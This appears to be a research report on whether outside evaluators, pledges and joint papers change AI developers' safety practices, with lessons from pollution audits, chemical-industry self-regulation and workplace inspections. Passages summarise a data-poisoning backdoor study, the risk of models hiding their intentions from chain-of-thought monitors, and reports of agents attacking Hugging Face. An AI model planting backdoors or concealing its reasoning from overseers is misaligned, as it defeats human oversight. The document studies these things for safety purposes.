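xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, reports that outside evaluators tested an early version of the model, mainly for catastrophic risks. CAISI announced its agreement with xAI on 5 May. Outside testing at xAI therefore began before the agreement, though CAISI might have been among the testers while the two sides were still negotiating.

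SpaceX bought xAI in February and later renamed it SpaceXAI. On 8 July, two months after the CAISI agreement, the company launched Grok 4.5, according to CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks*. Forkast reported that the model had no model card at launch, so as far as outsiders could see, the company had gone back to what it did with Grok 4. SpaceXAI has since published a card that covers hacking, biology, jailbreaks and mental health, among other subjects. The agreement's published terms do not require a card, and CAISI may have tested the model privately.

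The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content used to train their models. SpaceXAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6* (2026) is dated 12 August, the day Grok 4.6 went on the EU market. It contains little about safety, but it shows that the company can publish a legally required document on time.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* also includes three tests of how well the model can help with AI research. The index's reviewers criticised xAI in July for having no data on this, which may have prompted the tests. The company also had a commercial reason to run them, since good results help sell a model to programmers.

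In September the company launched Grok 4.7 with new safeguards. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports the company's claim that the model set records on two tests of blocking malicious biology and hacking requests. The safeguards could be a real improvement, but nothing connects them to CAISI. The White House accord, which xAI signed later that month, should soon provide a better test of whether agreements change the company's practices, because it is due to hire an external auditor by 31 December.

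### Why xAI's grade fell

xAI got a D and a score of 1.23 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025). It was fourth in that edition and again in December, as Fortune (2025) reported. In July 2026 it got an F and a score of 0.65, and fell to seventh of nine. In the intervening year it had published a final framework and several model cards, admitted outside evaluators and signed an agreement with the US government.

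The grade is almost no evidence of the CAISI agreement's effect, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, four weeks after the announcement. The grade may also be lower than xAI's documents deserve. The reviewers' evidence on testing came from the Grok 4.1 card, although the Grok 4.20 card was already out, and the index lists the August 2025 framework but not the December version. xAI could have pointed out the newer documents in the institute's survey, but it did not respond, according to Axios.

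The category grades help explain the fall. Z.ai and Alibaba both overtook xAI even though neither had published a safety framework. xAI did better than both on risk assessment and safety frameworks, the categories closest to its outside ties, but it got an F for current harms, where each of them got a C-. The institute had added two indicators to that category, on safety incidents and military use, which may account for part of the fall. The reviewers also criticised the images of children. xAI's product was doing serious harm even though the company had more safety policies and tests to show than Z.ai or Alibaba.

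Two lawsuits allege that xAI ignored warnings from its staff. Devin Kim, an early engineer, says xAI dismissed him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports Kim's claim that a co-founder, Jimmy Ba, tried to misrepresent a coding model's metrics to avoid an audit required by EU law, until Musk intervened. xAI had not commented when the report appeared. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports the state's allegations that Grok made sexual images of real children and that xAI disregarded staff warnings. No court has ruled on these claims. If Kim is right, the gap between policy and practice existed within xAI's management, because Ba was ignoring Musk's instructions to set up safety processes.

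### Anthropic's first evaluators

Anthropic was about two years old when it released Claude in March 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, had tested early versions of Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4 to see whether they could acquire resources and copy themselves without human help. It reported that they did not seem able to. No law required Anthropic to allow the tests, and it had not yet signed the White House commitments.

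That September, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for help with the tests of autonomous capabilities and credited it with originating the kind of policy that had inspired its own. These acknowledgements are good evidence that an evaluator influenced a young developer, because they concern specific parts of the policy. There is also less reason than usual to doubt a company's account of its own safety work, since Anthropic was crediting another organization.

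Anthropic was probably open to such advice because of its founders' aims. They had left OpenAI partly over how to develop AI safely, and in 2022 Anthropic was already publishing research on attacking its own models. It might well have written a safety policy without ARC Evals, though perhaps a different one and later.

Stated aims are not enough, however. Fortune notes that Musk had been calling AI an existential threat since 2014 and had campaigned for stricter regulation, yet xAI's first two years looked very different from Anthropic's. A more likely explanation is that Anthropic had staff dedicated to these risks who could use an evaluator's advice. HuffPost Greece's account of a safety team of a few people suggests that xAI had much less of this capacity. Two companies are too few to establish the point, and xAI was also trying to catch up with competitors that had a long head start.

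Early outside testing has not made Anthropic's safeguards reliable either. Dille (November 2026) reported in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* that safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all failed to stop federal investigators from developing detailed attack plans.

### Inflection's pledge and the loss of its staff

Inflection, a chatbot company founded in 2022, was the youngest of the seven companies that made the White House commitments in July 2023. It appeared beside Google and Microsoft as one of the country's leading developers, and Stuart and colleagues would expect this kind of association to help an unproven firm. But Inflection had announced $1.3 billion in new funding three weeks earlier, so the pledge can't have persuaded those investors.

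In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its staff. Inflection continued as a smaller business selling to companies. It had signed the White House commitments, which had no provision for a signatory that lost the people who were supposed to carry them out.

This also makes the score of 37% that Wang and colleagues gave Inflection harder to interpret, because it is based on what the company had disclosed by the end of 2024, nine months after most of the staff had left. Inflection may have scored low because it neglected its commitments from the start or because the original company collapsed, and only a score from before March 2024 could distinguish the two explanations. Some of the departed staff may have kept up the same practices at Microsoft, which was also a signatory, but Inflection's score would not reflect that.

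### Six other developers

The table's details on Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai come mainly from the July 2026 index. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is two years too old to count as a young developer, but it is a useful comparison. "Not found" means that no public record turned up, though one may exist.

| Developer | Founded | Outside ties | Safety framework | System cards | Published outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
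| Mistral | 2023 | Seoul commitments; EU code | None published | No biological or hacking risk tests reported for Large 3 | No pre-release tests found; scores on public safety benchmarks |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Chinese industry safety commitments | None published | No biological or hacking risk tests reported for V4 | CAISI tested its open models without an agreement |
| Z.ai | 2019 | Seoul commitments; Chinese industry safety commitments | None published | GLM-5 report gives a hacking score but no risk assessment | CAISI tested GLM-5.2; Z.ai commissioned no pre-release tests of GLM-5 |
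| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

By June 2026, neither Mistral nor Z.ai had published the framework it had promised under the Seoul commitments. xAI was late, but it did more than either company to keep the same promise. Mistral may have sent a framework to the European Commission, since the EU code requires one, but outsiders would not be able to see or use it.

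CAISI has published test results for the open models of DeepSeek and Z.ai, which have no known agreement with it, but none for Grok, even though xAI has signed an agreement. Outsiders can therefore learn more from CAISI about DeepSeek and Z.ai than about xAI.

The three youngest companies each raised about $2 billion in a single funding round in 2025, seemingly without any of the ties this section describes. This suggests that they did not need a government's endorsement to attract investors. The founders' careers probably attracted them instead. Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence co-founded OpenAI, Mira Murati of Thinking Machines was OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Reflection AI's founders came from Google DeepMind. Chicago Booth describes a similar effect in biotechnology, where Gilead Sciences attracted attention because its board included two former members of the US cabinet.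 An endorsement or testing agreement may matter more to these AI companies later, when they want to sell to governments or banks.

### Do newcomers learn from their ties?

A new company may learn from outside evaluators because it lacks routines that older companies have had time to develop. For example, an evaluator can show it how to test for dangerous biological knowledge. ARC Evals did something like this for Anthropic, and SecureBio did so on a smaller scale for xAI. Companies may also learn from criticism. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. The new tests in the Grok 4.6 card would fit that pattern.

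The argument that developers can gain credibility by signing agreements without changing much rests on how little some signatories did afterwards. Mistral and Z.ai published no framework. xAI missed two deadlines for its own, then launched Grok 4.5 without a model card two months after CAISI announced their agreement. NIST's announcement named xAI alongside Google DeepMind and Microsoft, a favorable comparison for a three-year-old company.

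Young developers have the most to learn and the least reputation to lose, so the age of the signers cannot show whether agreements mainly teach developers or mainly give them credibility. The type of agreement is more informative. In the two clearest cases of learning, specialists worked with the developer on a particular test. The Seoul pledge did not provide such specialists, and xAI published its subsequent documents close to legal deadlines. Pledges therefore seem mainly to give young developers credibility, while working with evaluators can teach them something if they have staff to act on it.

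The CAISI agreement could change xAI's safety practices or only improve its reputation. It provides for actual testing, but seven months after the announcement, nobody has publicly reported a change that xAI made because of it. CAISI could announce a young developer's first completed evaluation instead of the signing of its agreement, so that the developer gets credit only after allowing the testing.

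## Research papers written with academics and outside institutes

ARC Evals and SecureBio taught young developers something by working with their staff on particular tests. Joint research is another way for outside specialists to work closely with a developer. A co-authored paper can have three effects, each of which would leave different evidence:

- It can bring knowledge into the company. The developer would later use something that its co-authors knew and its own staff did not, such as a new test or filter.
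- It can lend the company standing. Investors, customers or officials would treat the developer better once the paper was out, even if it never used the results.
- It can shape what the academics study. They would turn to different questions after the company's money, data or models became available to them.

### University scientists in biotechnology

Zucker, Darby and Armstrong (2002) observe in *Commercializing Knowledge* that new discoveries are hard to pass on in writing because the codes and formulae that describe them develop slowly. A firm that wants to use a discovery early therefore has to work with the people who made it. On this account, the laboratory work matters more than the paper that comes out of it. The three researchers counted the articles that biotechnology firms' scientists wrote with leading university scientists. Firms with more of these articles obtained more patents,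 and other inventors cited those patents more often. Leading scientists may also have preferred to work with firms that were already strong, so the joint work may not explain the whole difference.

Luo, Koput and Powell (2009), in *Intellectual capital or signal?*, tried to separate what scientists contribute to a firm's research from what their presence does for its reputation. They followed more than 300 American biotechnology firms from 1988 to 1999. Firms with a higher proportion of scientists had more research partners and more financial partners. Scientists did more to attract partners to firms with few connections, and they mattered less for financial ties as partnerships became normal in the industry. Both patterns fit the idea that scientists act as a signal, which should help most when outsiders have little other information about a firm. But the study counted scientists on the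 firm's own staff, so its result doesn't directly cover academics who only write papers with a firm.

These studies measure patents, products and alliances, not safety. The difference matters because a drug company can sell what it learns from a co-author, but an AI developer may earn nothing from learning how to make its model refuse more requests. None of the studies discussed here, in biotechnology or AI, tests whether developers that write papers with outsiders have better safeguards.

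### What AI companies publish, and with whom

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, with 383 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and 795 from six leading American universities. When each organisation was credited only with its share of a paper's authors, the totals fell to 255 and 438. On average, about a third of a company safety paper's authors therefore worked elsewhere (1 − 255/383 ≈ 33%).

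Few of these outsiders seem to have come from the six universities, because Strauss and colleagues found "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the two groups in generative AI research. The rest presumably worked at other universities, institutes or companies. The counts are approximate because a language model sorted the papers and the researchers did not collect papers from Meta's own website.

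In AI research generally, *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that joint papers had become more common at leading conferences since 2017 and 2018. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that academics and company researchers still write together far less than they would if authors teamed up at random. Random pairing is a demanding comparison, since people mostly write with colleagues at their own institution, but the finding suggests that joint work remains the exception.

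The companies' safety papers concentrate on alignment and on testing before release. Only 4% of their generative AI papers, and 6% of the universities', dealt with high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about making better use of human feedback in training and 24% were about interpretability. None were about controlling models that might be misaligned or about risks from AI systems interacting with each other. Both problems were present when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two years later. The study is little help in assessing the role of outside authors, because it only included papers that were on the companies' websites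 or had a company employee as first author, so it could have missed work that outsiders led.

Training on human feedback is probably the clearest case of safety research that developers adopted. Delaney and colleagues explain that it began as a safety technique but also makes models more helpful to users. This gave developers a commercial reason to adopt it. They may not have one for other safety research, such as work on controlling a misaligned model.

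### A study of poisoned training data

Developers train their models partly on text from the public web, which almost anyone can add to. In a *poisoning attack*, someone plants documents there to give future models a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which is an enormous amount for a large model.

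In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed that, for the attacks they tried, it was wrong to assume an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data. The team came from UK AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

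The largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long. If an attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the training text, the share in one earlier study, it would have taken about 155,000 documents.

The paper's list of contributions shows that outsiders did much of the thinking. A researcher at the Turing Institute and one at UK AISI and Oxford ran the experiments that led to the central hypothesis. Javier Rando, of Anthropic and ETH Zurich, then designed and ran the largest training experiments with advice from two Anthropic colleagues. The knowledge therefore reached at least the Anthropic employees who worked on the paper.

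It is hard to tell whether the paper by Souly and colleagues changed how Anthropic prepares its training data. They call for research on defences, such as filtering data and searching trained models for backdoors, but report no change to Anthropic's practices. Anthropic might have made one without announcing it, since describing a defence can help attackers get round it. Crediting the paper would require evidence that Anthropic introduced a new filter or test after October 2025, aimed at small numbers of poisoned documents, and some sign that it had not already been planning to.

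Anthropic could also have had decent reasons to wait. A model that produces gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and the researchers did not test whether such a backdoor survives the safety training that normally follows. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

UK AISI also tests Anthropic's safeguards, so its staff may be reluctant to criticise people they write papers with. This paper is mildly reassuring because its main finding, that poisoning gets easier as training data grow, is unwelcome news for every large developer.

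### Keeping models' reasoning readable

The requests in another joint paper are much easier to check. In July 2025, 41 researchers, 22 of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) that developers might lose a useful way of supervising their models. They argued that current models have to write out their reasoning on sufficiently hard tasks, because their design gives them nowhere else to keep a long series of intermediate steps. A second system can read this chain of thought and flag signs that the model is planning to cheat.

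Developers could accidentally destroy this opportunity. If they reward reasoning for looking harmless, a model may learn to hide its intentions. New designs might also let models reason at length without using words.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create tests of *monitorability* (how well a monitor can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning) and to publish the results in system cards. They also wanted developers to weigh these results when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. For instance, a developer might go back to an earlier version if a model became harder to monitor during training.

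Other researchers soon took up the subject. In October 2025, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* cited the paper and proposed easy-to-run measures of two aspects of monitorability, legibility and coverage. This shows influence on research, but a method becomes a routine safety practice only when a developer applies it to each new model.

Some of this practice began at OpenAI before the joint paper. Five of the paper's six OpenAI authors had published research on monitoring models' reasoning in March 2025, and METR was checking GPT-5's reasoning for signs of cheating that summer. If OpenAI later did more of it, its own earlier work is at least as likely a cause as the paper.

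OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with Apollo is fairly close to what the paper recommended, because Apollo is to check whether OpenAI could detect signs of subversion in a model's reasoning. But the agreement covers only one assessment rather than regular ones, and it came 16 months after the paper. By then, the Hugging Face attack and Sam Altman's pledge had given OpenAI more pressing reasons to agree.

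There is also a hint that OpenAI's practice got worse. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, worked on the paper at UK AISI and Apollo before joining the company. If Korbak's warnings about how OpenAI monitored its agents were correct, the company was losing something its own senior researchers had publicly asked developers to protect.

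Their careers also show a limit of counting papers, because OpenAI could learn more from these three researchers by employing them than by reading their paper. Strauss and colleagues note that experts constantly move between universities and company laboratories, and co-authorship figures include none of that movement.

### What a name on a paper certifies

The monitorability paper states on its first page that it represents the views of the individual authors, not necessarily those of their institutions. Google DeepMind could therefore ignore every recommendation without breaking a promise, even with eleven employees among the authors.

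Brundage and colleagues explain in a note to their paper on auditing that each of the 48 listed authors contributed significant writing, research or review to at least one section. Except for Miles Brundage, the corresponding author, being listed does not mean that an author endorses all the paper's claims, and it does not imply endorsement by any author's employer. A reader who sees Stanford, Oxford and Cambridge on the first page can therefore conclude little more than that someone from each university worked on some part of the paper.

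Such notes are sensible, because people who disagree about details can still do useful work together. But readers outside the field may take a list of famous institutions as an endorsement. A statement of who did what, like the one in the poisoning study, is much more informative.

The monitorability paper also names four "expert endorsers" who are not among its authors, including Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Their endorsements add credibility to the argument, but they are not evidence that Thinking Machines or Safe Superintelligence follows the advice. Neither company is known to have a system card in which it could publish a monitorability score.

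Some organisations have concluded that they got too little in return for lending their names. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to study good practice with universities and charities. The digital rights group Access Now later resigned, saying it had not found that the partnership changed member companies' attitudes. According to VentureBeat's *What Big Tech and Big Tobacco research funding have in common*, the partnership's director, Terah Lyons, responded that changing the behaviour of large technology companies takes time.

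### Company money and academic research

Companies can also influence academics. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) checked whether computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had received awards or grants from any of 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They then repeated the count, this time including company funding for graduate study and any past employment, even internships. They classed professors as working on ethics if they had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI since 2015.

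The percentages they report exclude everyone whose funding they could not determine. The last column of the table shows how far the true share could be from the reported one if none or all of those people had such a tie.

| Professors and type of tie | Yes | No | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, direct funding | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
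| AI, direct funding | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| AI ethics, direct funding | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |
| All, any financial tie | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47–91% |
| AI ethics, any financial tie | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65–98% |

The most striking figure, 97%, is also the least reliable. A professor counts as a "yes" if their CV lists a single internship, but as a "no" only if their record is complete enough to rule out every kind of tie. Professors with incomplete records therefore usually count as "yes" or "unknown" and rarely as "no", which inflates the share.

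Even at the low end, though, nearly two-thirds of the ethics group had some financial tie. Direct funding was no more common in that group than among AI professors in general, so the figures give no reason to think companies singled out potential critics. It seems more likely that companies fund a lot of AI research and some of it concerns ethics.

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that academics who need grants will adapt their questions to what companies like, and that long exposure to a funder's outlook affects even honest people. They do not claim that companies intend to distort research, which they say they cannot prove. They compare this with the tobacco industry, whose research council paid for a lot of respectable science but steered most of the money away from the health effects of smoking. Litigation eventually exposed the tobacco industry's internal documents. The study shows that AI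 companies have the opportunity to influence research, but it does not compare what professors studied before and after they received the money.

Williams (2021), in *The paper has been very divisive*, reported that some researchers welcomed the analogy, while academics at another conference had rejected the paper as "conspiratorial". The computer scientist Rediet Abebe made a related argument at a conference in December 2020. She accepted that one person might keep funding separate from research, but expected that many people taking money from the same source would drift together towards work that serves it. This version seems more persuasive because it does not depend on anyone's bad faith. It also means that studying individual professors may miss the effect.

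Broader evidence is mixed. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) examined almost 11,000 conference papers. Authors rarely disclosed conflicts of interest, but industry papers considered social impact about as much as academic ones did. Companies also published on fashionable topics an average of two years earlier than academics, which could mean that academics follow their lead or only that companies have more computing power. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry funds a growing number of papers, and that these are more insular in what they cite than other papers.

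Academic research on safety has moved closer to the companies' concerns. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found that safety research grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of papers at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Silva attributes the shift partly to political and financial influence, but the count does not separate company authors from academics, or funded work from unfunded work. Models also became far more capable in those years, which would have drawn researchers to the subject anyway.

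Companies can affect academics' choice of topic without paying them. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the companies have detailed records of how people use their models and what goes wrong. They add that academic partnerships usually limit access tightly and require the company's approval before publication. An academic who wants to study chatbot persuasion in everyday use may have to seek a partnership on those terms or choose another subject. Abdalla and Abdalla think legislation could force companies to open their systems to academics with no ties to the companies.

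## Inspection, certification and auditing in other industries

Nobody can run a good experiment on the AI arrangements described so far, because there are about ten leading developers, each chose its own outside ties, and experts disagree about how to measure a model's safety. Researchers studying other industries have compared hundreds or thousands of factories, workplaces and hospitals. They could count outcomes such as injuries and deaths, and sometimes a lottery had decided who faced an inspection. Their studies give some idea of when outside checks change behaviour, though they can't show what METR or UK AISI achieves.

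### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The study most relevant to AI is about who chooses and pays an auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, the state's High Court required certain plants with a high potential to pollute to have a yearly environmental audit. An auditor made three visits of about a day each, measured the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

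Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee. The court anticipated this conflict of interest and set up safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. A plant that filed no audit risked closure.

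The safeguards did not work. Plants under this system reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors can't have been taking all the readings. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the regulator's review of them was mostly a formality.

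The researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements at some of the plants. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Auditors apparently even reported some very clean plants as only just meeting the limit, presumably because inventing a plausible number was cheaper than measuring.

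### Four reforms

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the result. It could no longer shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.
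- **Central payment.** Auditors got a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a common fund, whatever they reported. This covered the average cost of an honest audit and left a small profit.
- **Repeat checks.** Engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
- **Accuracy bonuses, in the second year only.** The more accurate half of the auditors, judged by the engineers' readings, earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

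Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on each other. If nobody repeats the measurements, an auditor can take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. And if plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when some of an auditor's readings are checked.

### Effects on the reports and on pollution

The table shows the position late in the second year for all pollutants together. The percentages are approximate, worked out from the paper's estimates.

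| Share of readings | Old system: auditors | Old system: engineers | New system: auditors | New system: engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Just within it (75–100% of the limit) | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |

Under the old system, auditors passed 29 percentage points more readings than the engineers did. Under the new system, the gap was about 5 points, roughly 80% smaller. Auditors still reported twice as many narrow passes as the engineers found, so some false reporting continued.

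In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both the old and new systems at once, and these firms were markedly less likely to report a pass under the new one. The same auditors reported more honestly when the reform changed how they were chosen, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work, so its effect did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the drop in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give decent reasons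 for thinking the extreme readings were genuine.

The share of plants' readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. Honest reports probably led plants to clean up mainly where the regulator was likely to punish them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over.

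The experiment can't show which of the four reforms mattered most, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped just as the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually start colluding with the auditors. They estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, its benefit at $7,300.

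### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried to improve without outside checks. In 1989 its main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care. Five years earlier, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes required members to work on reducing waste, for example, but did not say by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year.

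The association could expel members but by 2000 had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The pledges AI companies made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024 were similar in that companies set many of their own targets and no outside body verified the results.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used emissions reports that plants had to file with the federal government to follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies in the programme polluted more than this comparison predicted, and they improved no faster than the rest of the industry. In some of the estimates they improved more slowly,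 but that difference disappears when each firm is compared with itself over time. It is therefore safer to conclude that the programme didn't help its members improve than that it made them worse.

Over the same period the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. The figures for non-members rule out Responsible Care as the explanation for its members' improvement. Someone who looked only at members could easily have credited the program, and the AI pledges have no comparable group of non-signers.

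King and Lenox think that some companies used membership as cover. They also offer a more favourable interpretation, that the programme drew public attention to non-members, who then improved faster. If that is right, the programme did some good that comparing the two groups would not show. However, a later analysis estimated that membership raised the toxicity-weighted pollution of a company's plants by about 16% compared with statistically similar plants owned by non-members.

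### When self-regulation goes beyond appearances

King has since concluded more generally, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that an effective programme can discipline its members, either through pressure from campaign groups or because the government may regulate if the programme fails. It also has clear and impartial evaluation, often by third parties, and gives members a place to discuss problems and write new rules.

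King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with nuclear power. The scholar Joseph Rees studied the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and judged that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute was backed by a federal regulator. It twice gave the regulator its own assessment, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The threat of a shutdown may not be the whole explanation, because there were also fewer nuclear operators than chemical companies and they competed less with one another.

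Responsible Care changed after the criticism. The programme replied in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 all members needed third-party certification, according to Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna's *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019). King and Lenox's results are therefore evidence about membership without outside checks, and don't count against certification. King also cites a federal report that their research played a direct role in improving the programme. If so, an unflattering comparison published by outsiders led to changes that ten years of self-assessment had not.

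### Workplace inspections chosen by lottery

Safety inspectors often visit workplaces where something has just gone wrong. Injuries there would probably fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection, so ordinary inspection records are weak evidence of what inspections achieve.

California randomly selects some workplaces in high-injury industries for safety inspections. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the state had not inspected. Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries than expected from the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put companies out of business.

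Levine (2012) told a committee of Congress that the team had analysed the inspections the way scientists analyse a clinical trial. The US Department of Labor was more cautious in its review of the study. The researchers did not have the list from which the state had drawn workplaces to inspect, so they built a comparison group by matching workplaces on industry, region and other characteristics. The department accepted that inspections probably caused at least part of the improvement, but it rated the evidence only "moderate".

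The same researchers later studied a federal programme that used a true lottery to choose which of 13,251 highly dangerous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports that being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years. The result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. About a fifth of the chosen workplaces were never inspected, and about a quarter of the others were inspected anyway within three years, which would have made the difference between the groups smaller.

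In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated a larger effect for the same programme, with 9% fewer serious injuries over the five years after each inspection. The two estimates cover different periods, and the studies probably account for later inspections differently. Both estimates are averages over several years, so they don't show whether most of the benefit came in the first year. Together, the studies make it likely that inspections by an agency with legal powers prevent some injuries, though perhaps fewer than the first California estimate implied.

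The 2023 paper also found that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where they would do the most good. Choosing targets well also matters for a body like UK AISI, which can't test everything. But the agency had years of injury records it could use to predict where inspections would help most, and no AI tester has comparable records.

### Hospital deaths while inspectors are in the building

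The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, visits them unannounced every 18 to 36 months. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during the week of a visit with those admitted in the three weeks before and after it. All the patients were on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Because the study compared each hospital with itself, lasting differences between good and bad hospitals can't explain any difference in mortality between the two groups.

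Of the patients admitted during a visit, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the surrounding weeks. After adjusting for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). That is small, but it amounts to roughly 290 deaths across the 244,787 admissions in inspection weeks. The adjusted gap was three times as large in major teaching hospitals.

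Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that the reduction in mortality faded shortly after the inspectors left. Hospital infections, which inspectors pay particular attention to, did not improve. The researchers suspect that doctors and nurses were more alert because someone was watching. If they are right, the visits temporarily improved care in ways that the inspectors' checklists didn't capture, but left the hospitals' routines largely unchanged.

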